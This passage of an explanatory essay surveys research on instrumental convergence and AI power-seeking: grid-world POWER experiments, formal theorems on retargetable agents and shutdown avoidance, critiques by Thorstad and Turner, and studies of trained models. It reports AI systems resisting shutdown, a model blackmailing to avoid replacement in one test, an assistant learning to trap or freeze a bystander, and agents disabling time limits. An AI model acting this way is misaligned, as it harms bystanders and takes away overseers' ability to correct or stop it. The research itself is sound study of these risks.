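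Such links could also give a system a reason to do harm. Turner mentions a system that commits to making its own half as bad as possible by human standards unless the left half turns out exactly as it wants. People in the left half would never see the threat carried out, but they might predict it and change their behaviour. The system would then have power over them even though it couldn't directly affect anything in their half.

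## Two agents in one environment: experiments in small grid worlds

Most of the models so far treat the other party as part of the environment, for example as a chance of shutdown or a barrier that takes energy to cross. They don't measure what that party can still achieve. Jacob Stavrianos worked with Turner on an early attempt to measure this, starting from the intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents will fight over resources. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER separately for a human and an AI that share a small grid. Their post is the last of three in *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a series on whether AI systems that learn faster than people will compete with them by default.

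### Which agent adapts to which

With two agents, how well one can do depends on what the other does. We could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither agent gains by changing its own policy alone. But a world can have several equilibria, and each would give different values for POWER. Harris and his coauthor avoid the problem by having the agents learn one after the other:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI.
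2. Find the human's best policy in a world where the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze that policy, and find the AI's best policy against it.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and average how well each agent does from each state.

The human's POWER in state s is then

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over pairs of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

This formula resembles the single-agent one, but V_H is now the reward that the human's frozen policy earns once the AI has adapted to it. The AI's POWER has the same form, except that the AI's policy is the best available. The order of learning represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed by comparison.

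The human's POWER therefore no longer measures only ability. A human who could learn again, with the AI's policy held fixed, would do at least as well and possibly better. Some of the measured loss may come from the human's outdated policy rather than a lack of options.

### The same goal, unrelated goals and mixtures

The first experiments use an open three-by-three grid. Each agent can be in any cell, including the one the other agent is in, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. Rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the single-agent examples.

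When the two agents always have the same reward function, their POWER is identical in every state. The human's POWER is 0.914 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.921 if they trade places. The human thus gains slightly more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own, because the AI makes better use of that freedom in pursuing their common goal.

When the two reward functions are statistically independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5. The human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and less when the AI is in the centre too. The AI's POWER depends on its own position and hardly at all on the human's. The agents' final goals are unrelated, but the states useful to one tend to be bad for the other. The study calls this "instrumental misalignment by default".

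To study goals that partly agree, the experimenters gave both agents the same reward function with probability β and independent ones otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWER rises from −0.5 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1, and crosses zero at about β = 0.2. At that point, the AI has exactly the human's goal one time in five and an unrelated goal otherwise, which is very different from always having a goal that resembles the human's a little. Other ways of mixing the goals would give a different curve, so we shouldn't read 0.2 as the amount of agreement that would make an AI safe.

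The correlation between POWERs is also a coarse measure of conflict. Two friends who build things together in the video game Minecraft might have positively correlated POWER overall, but if one mines a block of gold, the other can't mine that block.

### Why independent goals produced a negative correlation

The agents' POWER conflicts even on the open grid, where they can walk through each other, neither can use anything up, and nothing the AI does limits where the human can go. This is because Harris and simonsdsuo attach rewards to joint states, as they explain in a footnote, so each agent's reward depends on where both of them are. When the AI takes a step, it changes the reward at every cell the human could move to.

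A smaller example shows how this creates the conflict. Suppose only the next step matters, and each agent either has to stay where it is or can choose between two moves. The human follows a policy from a world where the AI moves randomly, so the human picks the move with the better average result over the AI's possible moves. The AI knows the human's policy and takes the better of its own moves.

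| Human's moves | AI's moves | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The human's POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.62 when the AI gains a second move, because the human can then choose only an average of two joint states, rather than the one it ends up in. The AI's POWER doesn't depend on the human's moves. The correlation between the two agents' POWER across the four rows is −0.17, so even this tiny world has misalignment by default.

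Suppose the agents can pass through each other. If each agent's reward depends only on its own position, the AI's moves don't affect the human, and the correlation is exactly zero on any grid. The correlation is also zero if each agent's reward is the sum of one term for its own position and one for the other agent's. The −0.5 correlation therefore depends on the reward functions as much as on the grid.

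Under these reward functions, a human's favourite cell may be the top left when the AI is in the centre, but the bottom right once the AI moves one cell over. People do care where others are, so some dependence is realistic, but few real goals are this sensitive to someone else's position. I think the open-grid result shows that an unpredictable neighbour reduces your control if your goals depend on what the neighbour does. It is weak evidence that agents with unrelated goals will compete for anything.

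### A maze, with and without blocking

The larger experiments use a maze with 31 open cells in a seven-by-seven grid. The agents' goals are independent throughout. In one version the agents can share a cell, which gives 961 joint states. In the other they can't, which leaves 930 joint states and lets one agent block the other.

| Discount rate | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they can't |
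| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation is negative in all four cases, as it was on the small grid. The maze differs from the small grid in both size and layout, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Short-sighted agents conflict less when they can't share a cell. Harris and simonsdsuo compare two states in which the human is in the same place but the AI is either next to the human in a corridor or at a junction. When the agents can share a cell, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction, where the AI has more moves. When they can't, the figures are 0.640 and 0.651. The order reverses because the AI in the corridor now blocks the human's way. The AI also has less POWER when it is next to the human, so both agents benefit from being apart even though their goals are unrelated.

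Conflict between far-sighted agents is worse when the AI can block the human in, which it can do at a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The human's POWER is low in two cells of that corridor when the AI is close enough to shut it in. The AI's POWER is highest in those same states, while it is still two steps away from the position where it could block the exit. Having the option to block raises the AI's POWER, but to use it the AI would have to stay at the mouth of the corridor and give up going anywhere else. This pattern appeared fairly abruptly as the experimenters raised the discount rate past about 0.9.

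Whether the AI gains by holding the human in place also depends on the reward functions. It can gain if it gets reward for particular pairs of positions. If each agent is very far-sighted and cares only about its own position, the AI would stay at the mouth forever only if that were its favourite cell, which is true of about one goal in thirty. In that case the human would have only two cells to settle in, and its POWER would be 2/3, compared with about 0.97 if it could reach the rest of the maze.

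A second exit from the corridor would prevent this under either kind of goal, because the AI can't stand in two places at once. One agent's gain is therefore most clearly the other's loss in layouts where a narrow passage is the only way to somewhere worth going. In open spaces and loops, the agents can go around each other, so both can keep nearly all their options.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) finds that narrow passages are also valuable when measured by empowerment, which doesn't involve goals. On an open grid, a single agent has the most empowerment in the centre. When the experimenters add walls, the gaps in the walls have high empowerment. When the agent needs a key to enter part of the grid, an agent that maximises empowerment fetches the key first and then goes to the centre. The experiment has only one agent, but it suggests that two would get in each other's way at the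 gaps, which are useful to both but may have room for only one.

### How far the grid results reach

The agents in the 2022 study are tabular, meaning that a computer works out the best action for each state separately and stores it in a table. This removes any doubt about whether the AI found its best policy, but it is feasible only in tiny worlds. A reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still protect themselves and fight over resources if neither could be sure what the other was thinking. The model can't be used to test this, because the AI knows the human's policy perfectly.

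A correlation of −0.54 measures how consistently the agents' POWER moves in opposite directions, but not how much either agent loses, so the size of the effects matters too. In the pair of maze states where the agents can share a cell, moving the AI from the corridor to the junction lowers the human's POWER by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on a handful of examples from the hundreds of experiments they ran. They expect misalignment by default to be robust but say they could be wrong. They suggest trying rewards that are zero in most states and very high in a few, as many real rewards are. Early tests also indicated that the AI's behaviour during the human's training matters a lot. A human trained alongside an AI with a fixed, predictable routine was easier to exploit later than one trained alongside a random AI.

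### Helping one person at another's expense

More recent experiments replace the AI's random goals with a helpful one. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a grid with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learns by trial and error to increase the user's empowerment, without knowing what either person wants. Empowerment here is how much information the person's actual actions carry about later states, not the maximum those actions could carry.

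In one layout, the user starts trapped in a corner, and the only way through is a hallway with room for one. The assistant learns to push a box to the right, which frees the user but shuts the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside without pushing the box. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never does, because its objective doesn't depend on the bystander.

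The experimenters then moved the goals and a key around to make 110 versions of this layout. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them, including versions where the two people wanted different things. In the other four, a goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there. The conflict therefore came from the assistant's ability to push the box into the hallway, not from the people's goals. This supports the conclusion from the dead-end corridor without relying on random rewards for pairs of positions.

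Bottlenecks alone don't determine whether the effect occurs. Across a wider range of randomly generated grids, between 27 and 96 per cent showed it, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, and more capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander. An assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but harmed the bystander about as much. Pulling lets an assistant undo a push, but that protects the bystander only if the assistant has some reason to do it.

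In one version, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this more often as training went on, although it had no goal of harming anyone. The user's empowerment rose as the freezing became more frequent, probably because a bystander who can't move can't get in the user's way or make the results of the user's actions harder to predict.

Yang and colleagues also prove a general condition. Suppose the assistant takes actions that help the user but lower the bystander's long-term empowerment by at least δ each time, and that it takes them η more times, in discounted total, than a reference assistant would. The bystander ends up worse off if ηδ is greater than its gains from the assistant's other behaviour. This condition mostly adds up losses and gains, and it can't be used to predict which layouts are dangerous. But it explains why one assistant can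 cause harm in a grid where another doesn't.

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant harmed the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals than with the original assistant. A plain sum also allows a large gain for one person to outweigh a loss for another. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* proposes an objective that penalises inequality.

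### Equal strength, and the power to do harm

In all these experiments, only the AI adapts. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, let every agent adjust to the others. Each agent tries to increase its own empowerment and treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its control. The method calculates empowerment by updating each agent's distribution over possible actions in turn, until no agent can gain by changing only its own. The 2022 study avoided this kind of equilibrium, but it is manageable here because the method uses a linear approximation of the real dynamics.

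When an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, one comes to dominate if it is much stronger, and they cooperate if they are about equally strong. This qualifies the 2022 results, because those experiments gave the AI an advantage by design. The competition they found may be partly a result of that imbalance, and we can infer little about two agents who can both respond from a negative correlation between a dominant AI and a human who can't. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the same selfish motive produced no leader, and the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions.

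*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines one agent's power over another by the harm it could do, which neither empowerment nor the correlation between POWERs measures directly. This power is the reward the second agent would lose if the first acted against it for a single step and then went back to its usual policy. The first agent therefore has no power over the second if all its actions are equally bad for the second, however bad they are.

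This measure gives very different values for the two kinds of blocked passage. An AI that stands at the entrance to a corridor for one step and then leaves delays the human by about a step, so its power over the human is small, even though it could trap the human by staying. If the AI can push a box into the only exit and nobody can pull it out, the AI can confine the human permanently in one step.

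## From counting goals to predicting trained agents

The models so far show which choices would serve most goals in a given environment. To predict what a particular agent will do, we also need to know which goals it is likely to have and how those goals affect its choices. For example, if a builder trained the robot in the hall to press the switch, it may do so even though most rearrangements of its rewards favour the door.

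### Two objections from Thorstad

Thorstad argues that the theorems support a different claim from the one the case for catastrophe needs. That case requires many agents to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, while the theorems of Turner and colleagues are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Showing that a system would resist shutdown helps rebut the claim that we could just switch off a system that was trying to take over, but it gives no reason to expect a system to try. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting.

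Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two arguments for this. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and has to keep those resources away from people who might close its options off. But wanting to keep options open isn't the same as wanting as many as possible, and Gallow argues that disempowering people might remove some options. The second is that the theorems show agents seeking POWER. But high POWER only means that an agent is in a good position to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

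I think Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove. But a system that resisted shutdown would be a serious problem even if it did not aim to dominate, because people would lose a simple way to stop it if its goal turned out to be wrong.

Thorstad's second objection is that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the goal it has, and the other goals in its orbit matter only if it could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky not to be one.

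Giving him more crimes to choose from doesn't make him more likely to harm her. Suppose he could also blackmail her, at −150, or murder her, at −500. There are now 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions, and helping is best in only six of them. But the number of available crimes played no part in forming his values.

One possible reply is that counting can predict an outcome even when we know little about its cause. A commenter on Turner's work gives the example of gas in two connected containers. In almost every arrangement of the particles, each container holds close to half of them, so we can predict a nearly even split no matter how someone closes the opening between the containers. This prediction works because the particles' motion mixes them without favouring either container. But developers use training to favour some goals over others, so the comparison holds only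 if training leaves the relevant part of the goal to chance.

Another reply is that training might favour power-seeking goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that has a misaligned goal but behaves well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour earns high reward, so training reinforces the misaligned goal behind it. Once the system detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. A causal route from training to a dangerous goal would answer Thorstad's objection, but this one starts with a system that already has such a goal. A well-meaning system could earn the same reward, so something else has to explain why training would produce the misaligned system more often.

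Thorstad expects broad training to make serious mistakes about goals less likely. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This is evidence that a model can recognise a bad interpretation of its instructions, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the chance to act.

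### Are simple goals safer?

Turner proved in 2021 that the goals that favour seeking power can't all be complicated in environments that meet the conditions of the earlier theorems. So even if training tends to produce simple goals, that alone doesn't rule out goals that favour seeking power.

The proof uses a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to reward functions that a short computer program can calculate. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Some reward functions favour the option without power, such as one that rewards the robot only for being off. We can turn such a function into one that favours the door by adding an instruction to its program that swaps "off" and "workshop". If the instruction takes C bits, the new program has 2⁻ᶜ times the weight of the old one.

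The swap never turns two reward functions into the same one, so we can add up the weights:

P(seeking power is strictly best) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × P(not seeking power is best)

Here P is the total probability under the simplicity prior, and the second group contains the reward functions that lead the agent to choose the alternative without power. So a preference for simplicity can't rule out power-seeking goals if it allows goals in the second group.

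But the bound is very weak. If C were 15 bits, the bound would guarantee power-seeking goals only 1/32,768 as much probability as the others. A prior could satisfy it and still make power-seeking extremely unlikely. The proof also uses just one swap, so the bound doesn't get stronger when seeking power leaves more outcomes open.

Turner thinks the true probability is much higher, because many different swaps turn one kind of goal into the other, and because a power-seeking goal may have a short program of its own. Only the second reason could show that power-seeking goals are more likely than the others. Specifying one swap out of many takes extra bits, and the weights of all the possible added instructions sum to no more than 1, so adding up swaps could show at best that power-seeking goals are as likely as the others. To use the second reason, we would have to know which goals are simple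 for the system in question.

### Goals built from features

A simplicity prior still allows any assignment of rewards that a program can compute. In practice, developers usually reward an agent for things they can measure, such as pellets eaten or touchdowns scored. We can call these features. In the simplest case, the reward for a state s is a weighted sum

R(s) = α₁f₁(s) + α₂f₂(s) + …

where f₁(s) is the amount of the first feature in that state and α₁ is its weight. The environment and the choice of features are fixed, so only the weights can vary.

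Most rearrangements of rewards among states are then impossible to express. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left, where two final places both contain triangles, or right, where three final places contain circles and stars. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five places. If the reward depends only on the shape, both triangles must be worth the same, and there are only six ways to assign three different weights to the shapes.

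The symmetry argument still works if we swap weights instead of the rewards of single states. Two of the three shapes are on the right, so going right is best for four of the six assignments of weights. This guarantees a majority of two-thirds of each orbit, whereas counting places would guarantee only half.

The majority disappears with some other features. If the only features are whether the agent is running or off, each has the higher weight half the time, no matter how many places a running agent could visit. As with Dreamland, the result depends on how many outcomes the goal distinguishes.

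Features can also break a symmetry that is obvious on a map. In another example, the features are the agent's two coordinates. Going left leads through (−1, 0) to (−1, −1), and going right leads through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Rotating the map 180 degrees about the starting point would swap the two sides, but no swap of the weights turns the left-hand places into the right-hand ones. If both weights are negative, for example, the agent goes left, and it still goes left after the weights are swapped.

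Turner's general condition is that if we consider a goal plausible and it favours the smaller set of outcomes, we must also consider its swapped version plausible. Counting more goals as plausible can make this condition easier to satisfy, by adding missing swapped versions, or harder, by adding goals whose swapped versions are still missing.

Turner applies the idea to an agent that learns to play the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If every weight is zero, it learns nothing from training. If every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away and collect no more. If at least one weight is positive and training works well, it learns to gather that resource, which requires it to survive. Developers have little reason to make all the weights negative, so we can expect agents of this kind to try to survive. Turner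 admits that we could have worked out most of this without the theorems. The analysis also relies on knowing what developers are likely to reward, which is the kind of information Thorstad finds missing from a count of permutations.

### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli remove the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any decision procedure that takes a setting θ and gives the probability that the agent's outcome is in a set A or a set B. The setting could be the agent's utility function, the reward function developers use in training, or a number.

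A procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely into one that makes B more likely. In every orbit, at least as many settings then favour B as favour A. If n different rearrangements do this, settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, provided that all the new settings are allowed and no two rearrangements produce the same one. Limits on features matter because they affect which new settings are allowed.

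For example, suppose Pac-Man can end the game by dying to a nearby ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 0, 5 and 10 to these outcomes. Set A contains only the death, and set B contains the two fruit outcomes.

| How Pac-Man chooses | Death more likely | Fruit more likely | Equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the best outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 |
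| Takes the worst outcome | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks at random from outcomes worth at least 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Picks at random from all three outcomes | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Always runs into the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rules are retargetable, but the last one isn't. For example, a Pac-Man that takes the worst outcome dies when death has the value 0, but eats the cherry if the values of death and the cherry are swapped. Averaged over the six assignments, Pac-Man survives with probability 2/3 under each of the first four rules. The same is true of any rule that responds only to the outcomes' values, because it picks each outcome equally often over a whole orbit.

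The result therefore depends on the agent being able to carry out a choice, but not on it choosing well. A Pac-Man that follows the fourth rule selects a final outcome at random and then steers to it, rather than moving through the maze at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination instead of turning the steering wheel at random.

The setting also doesn't have to represent a goal. In another of their examples, it is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and survives if it is any of the other five. They also show that any rule based on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable when B contains copies of A. They cover a simple learner too, which tries several actions, estimates the reward from each and then keeps taking the one with the highest estimate.

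### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. They analyze the game semi-formally rather than running a training experiment.

At the start, the player has five actions, including climbing down a ladder. A procedure that picks whichever first action has the highest reward will choose something other than the ladder for most reward functions, by at least 4 to 1. But if the player would die without taking the ladder, an agent that valued actions for their own sake would usually die, while one that valued later outcomes would usually take the ladder and survive. The theorem applies to both agents.

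In the next case, the reward depends on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. A player who leaves the first room can reach many more screens than one who stays, because the rooms, scores and collections of items can all differ. If any screen can have any reward and the agent picks the reachable screen with the highest one, it leaves the room for an overwhelming majority of reward functions. This result comes from the game's layout and the way the screen displays it.

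Realistic training has two further limits. Developers would probably reward only the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, and the learning algorithm has to discover how to get them. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never learned to leave the first room. Changing the reward for a sword in another room would therefore not change what it learned, so its training isn't retargetable away from the first room.

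Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. In the first room, the player can finish with nothing or with a key. By exploring, it can also finish with a sword, or with both. Turner and Tadepalli assume that every item has a different positive weight. If the trained player stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise it would have left to get the sword. Swapping the two weights then makes it leave. A player that could reliably collect both items would leave for any positive weights.

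The Go-Explore algorithm can probably explore the whole level, so its training should be even more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this will hold in general, because a useful training method can teach many different tasks. They infer that sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions.

The game supports the first part of this argument better than the second. An environment can influence a trained agent only through outcomes that training can find, and better algorithms find more of them. But developers don't choose reward functions at random from an orbit. Turner and Tadepalli also note that developers may want power-seeking. For example, a mapping robot should be able to keep other people from switching it off.

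### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out some goals, because an agent with those goals would have behaved differently. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what we can expect from the goals that remain. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. The remaining goals, called the training-compatible goal set, are all the reward functions for which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training.

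In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. It can't get back to any state from its training. The rewards for the states it can reach from there had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can rearrange them and the resulting goal is still compatible with the training. The theorem about retargetable procedures then applies.

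The proof swaps the reward for being shut down, which the agent gets only once, with the reward for a state that it can keep revisiting. Let V be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. If V is above 1, the swap turns every goal that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals, which is 90 per cent if n is 9.

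More states have a V above 1 as the agent becomes more far-sighted. If the agent reaches a state after k steps and can stay there, V is γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). At a discount rate of 0.5, only states one step away qualify. At 0.9, states up to 22 steps away qualify, and at 0.99, states up to 459 steps away do.

Krakovna and Kramar's model gives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in the robot's world being off earned reward at every later step. With a discount rate of 0.9, a state one step away where the agent can stay has a V of 10, so the agent avoids shutdown unless being off has more than ten times that state's reward. The share of goals that favour staying on can therefore be well above n/(n + 1).

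The same feature of the model explains why Krakovna and Kramar need rewards that aren't negative. Suppose every reward were between −2 and −1. The agent would get a total reward of at least −2 by shutting down and at most −10 by staying in the other state, so it would choose shutdown under every rearrangement. Whether an agent avoids shutdown thus depends partly on whether its rewards for running are positive or negative, even when the layout of the environment is the same.

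Krakovna and Kramar list six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The agent is far-sighted.
- No state from training is reachable from the new state.

The second and last assumptions seem the most doubtful to me. Together, they let the agent's values in a new situation be unrelated to its values in training. This won't happen if the agent's goal is made of features, because the same features will usually appear in both situations. An agent that learned to value coins will value them in a new level too, and we can't change how much it values a new coin without changing how it would have behaved towards the old ones.

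In CoinRun, both plausible goals would still give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, since it has to stay on to reach either the coin or the end of the level. So the prediction can be right even when the random draw of goals is unrealistic. But it then depends on both goals requiring the agent to stay on, and a third plausible goal might not require that. For example, a goal that also values obeying a shutdown command might fit all of the agent's training too.

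### Turner's later view

In May 2023, Turner added a note to his 2021 post on the power-seeking theorems, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of reinforcement learning, because reward functions aren't goals, real policies aren't optimal, and reward usually works by determining how training updates a neural network.

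Suppose the robot's developers give a reward of 4 for reaching the garden, but the robot never goes through the gate during training. An optimal robot would head for the garden, but the trained robot never received that reward, so training did nothing to strengthen the actions that lead there. If the robot had often reached the garden, training would have strengthened whatever led it through the gate. That might be a habit of opening gates, with no representation of the reward.

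Turner considers the later work with Tadepalli more realistic because it treats the reward function as an input to training and studies the resulting behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli say that a capable algorithm may not produce an agent that tries to maximise its reward. The verdict on the 2021 post is therefore a criticism of using results about optimal policies to predict trained ones. It doesn't make those results false, and they may still describe agents that plan well enough towards a fixed goal, but they don't show whether training produces such agents.

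More recently, Turner has argued that instrumental convergence always depends on an AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how it computes its next action. He was responding to the claim that danger lies in the space of possible plans, whatever kind of AI chooses among them. In his example, someone in a hallway can go through one of two one-way doors, which lead to a room of apples and a room of bananas. The hallway makes it impossible to have both fruits within the next few minutes, but it doesn't determine which door the person chooses.

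The same distinction applies to dangerous plans. Suppose the best dangerous plan for a difficult task has a 90 per cent chance of success and the best safe plan has 70 per cent. The environment determines this difference of 20 percentage points, which Turner calls the alignment tax. An AI that cares only about success will choose the dangerous plan, while one that rejects unsafe plans will accept the lower chance. If the task can't be done safely, the danger comes from attempting it, whatever the AI is like.

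Turner also separates two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals favour similar actions. Success-conditioned convergence, a term he introduced, is the claim that most plans that achieve some difficult goal are dangerous. In the second claim, the meaning of "most" depends on how plans are weighted. Counting every plan equally, or giving short plans more weight, is an assumption about how an AI finds and selects plans.

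I think Turner is right, though he defines psychology so broadly that his claim is almost true by definition. The more important question is how many kinds of psychology lead to the same behaviour. The Pac-Man example suggests that many do, as long as they respond to the values of outcomes and treat the outcomes alike in other respects. An AI that is specifically averse to some plans fails the second condition. Differences in psychology may also affect behaviour less in some environments, as in Tarsney's argument that convergence predicts more when agents could gain near-absolute power.

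### Evidence from trained models

The counting results and the feature-based account predict different effects of changing an environment. If we add ten more rooms behind a door, all with the same contents, the counting results predict that more agents will choose that door. The feature-based account predicts no such increase, because an agent whose goal depends on the contents has no new reason to choose it.

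Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how trained agents behave when their environment changes. They trained agents on one task or several in sequence, using more than 100 training sequences, and tested them in more than 250 environments not used in training. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. This supports describing a trained agent's goal in terms of features rather than treating its values in new states as a random draw. It also means the same new environment can affect agents with different training histories differently.

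Evidence from language models also shows that training matters. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined a version of Google's Gemini that had received supervised fine-tuning (SFT) but no later reinforcement learning. In SFT, a model learns to imitate example responses, which often come from another model, called the teacher. One behaviour they studied was blackmail in a well-known test where a model working as a company's email agent learns that it is about to be replaced and finds information it could use to stop this.

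Engels and Nanda compared training data for Gemini and Olmo, an open model, and traced blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, getting the responses from a different teacher removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out of the training did not. The scenario was the same each time, so its structure can't explain the difference. The scenario made blackmail possible and potentially useful as an instrumental goal, since a model that is replaced can no longer pursue its task, but the training determined whether the model did it.

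Engels and Nanda describe the scenario as highly contrived, and a result about one family of models may not hold for others. The result also concerns imitation, where a model can learn a behaviour without being rewarded for it. In reinforcement learning, the environment influences behaviour more directly, because behaviour that earns reward becomes more frequent.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this influence. In the training method it describes, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that do better than average. If a fraction π of attempts show a behaviour, and those attempts beat the average by Ā, then each batch of training increases the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

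Δθ = κη × π × Ā

where κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of attempts and has an advantage of 1 gets the same push as one that appears in 10 per cent and has an advantage of 0.1. If a behaviour never appears, it gets no push, however useful it would have been. This is the same limit that kept DQN in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The developers tested predictions based on starting frequency and advantage across 318 training runs. A behaviour's frequency after SFT helped predict its frequency after reinforcement learning, but some frequencies changed greatly during reinforcement learning. Predictions were more accurate when they also accounted for how much the reward favoured each behaviour. Environmental structure enters the formula through Ā, since the environment and the reward together determine how much a behaviour gains. The starting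 frequency π depends on earlier training.

A model usually trains on many tasks, and a behaviour that helps in all of them is reinforced by each. *Physics of RL*, a blog post based on a toy model, compares reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get reward, with habits that earn reward without such reasoning. In the toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over these habits. Enough extra diversity can make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start. When initial rarity and diversity are both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line.

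A rough calculation with the Beam formula shows why. Suppose training is divided equally among N kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which appears in 10 per cent of attempts at that task and is useless elsewhere. Reward-seeking appears in 1 per cent of attempts at every task and, when it appears, has the same advantage as the tricks. Each trick then appears in 10/N per cent of all attempts, so training reinforces reward-seeking more than any one trick if N is above 10. If reward-seeking initially appears in only 0.1 per cent of attempts, N has to be above 100.

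Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general framework for measuring why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the framework on several training set-ups and models. Arguments about how traits spread are mostly qualitative so far, and the researchers want the framework's measurements to provide a common basis for testing them.

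The toy model's prediction about diverse training resembles Bostrom's thesis, with tasks in place of final goals. A strategy that helps with many tasks spreads through training, even if the trained model never infers that the strategy is useful. But seeking reward isn't the same as seeking power over people, and the argument also covers harmless skills that help with many tasks, such as arithmetic.

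Whether avoiding shutdown would spread in this way depends on the training environments. If every task ends after a fixed number of steps whatever the model does, trying to stay on earns no extra reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. If a model can disable a time limit and use the extra steps to earn more reward, training will strengthen that behaviour whenever it appears. The more tasks have a time limit the model can disable, the more general the habit is likely to be. Developers can therefore change what a model learns about shutdown by changing its training environments, without changing the rewards for finishing each task.

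Such a habit might not carry over to the next model. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* says the organisation has made tests of current models its second priority because they can't be used to predict what the next generation will do. It now mainly studies how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, shape behaviour. Longer tasks also give an agent more time to benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources, so future training environments may have more of the structure that makes power useful.
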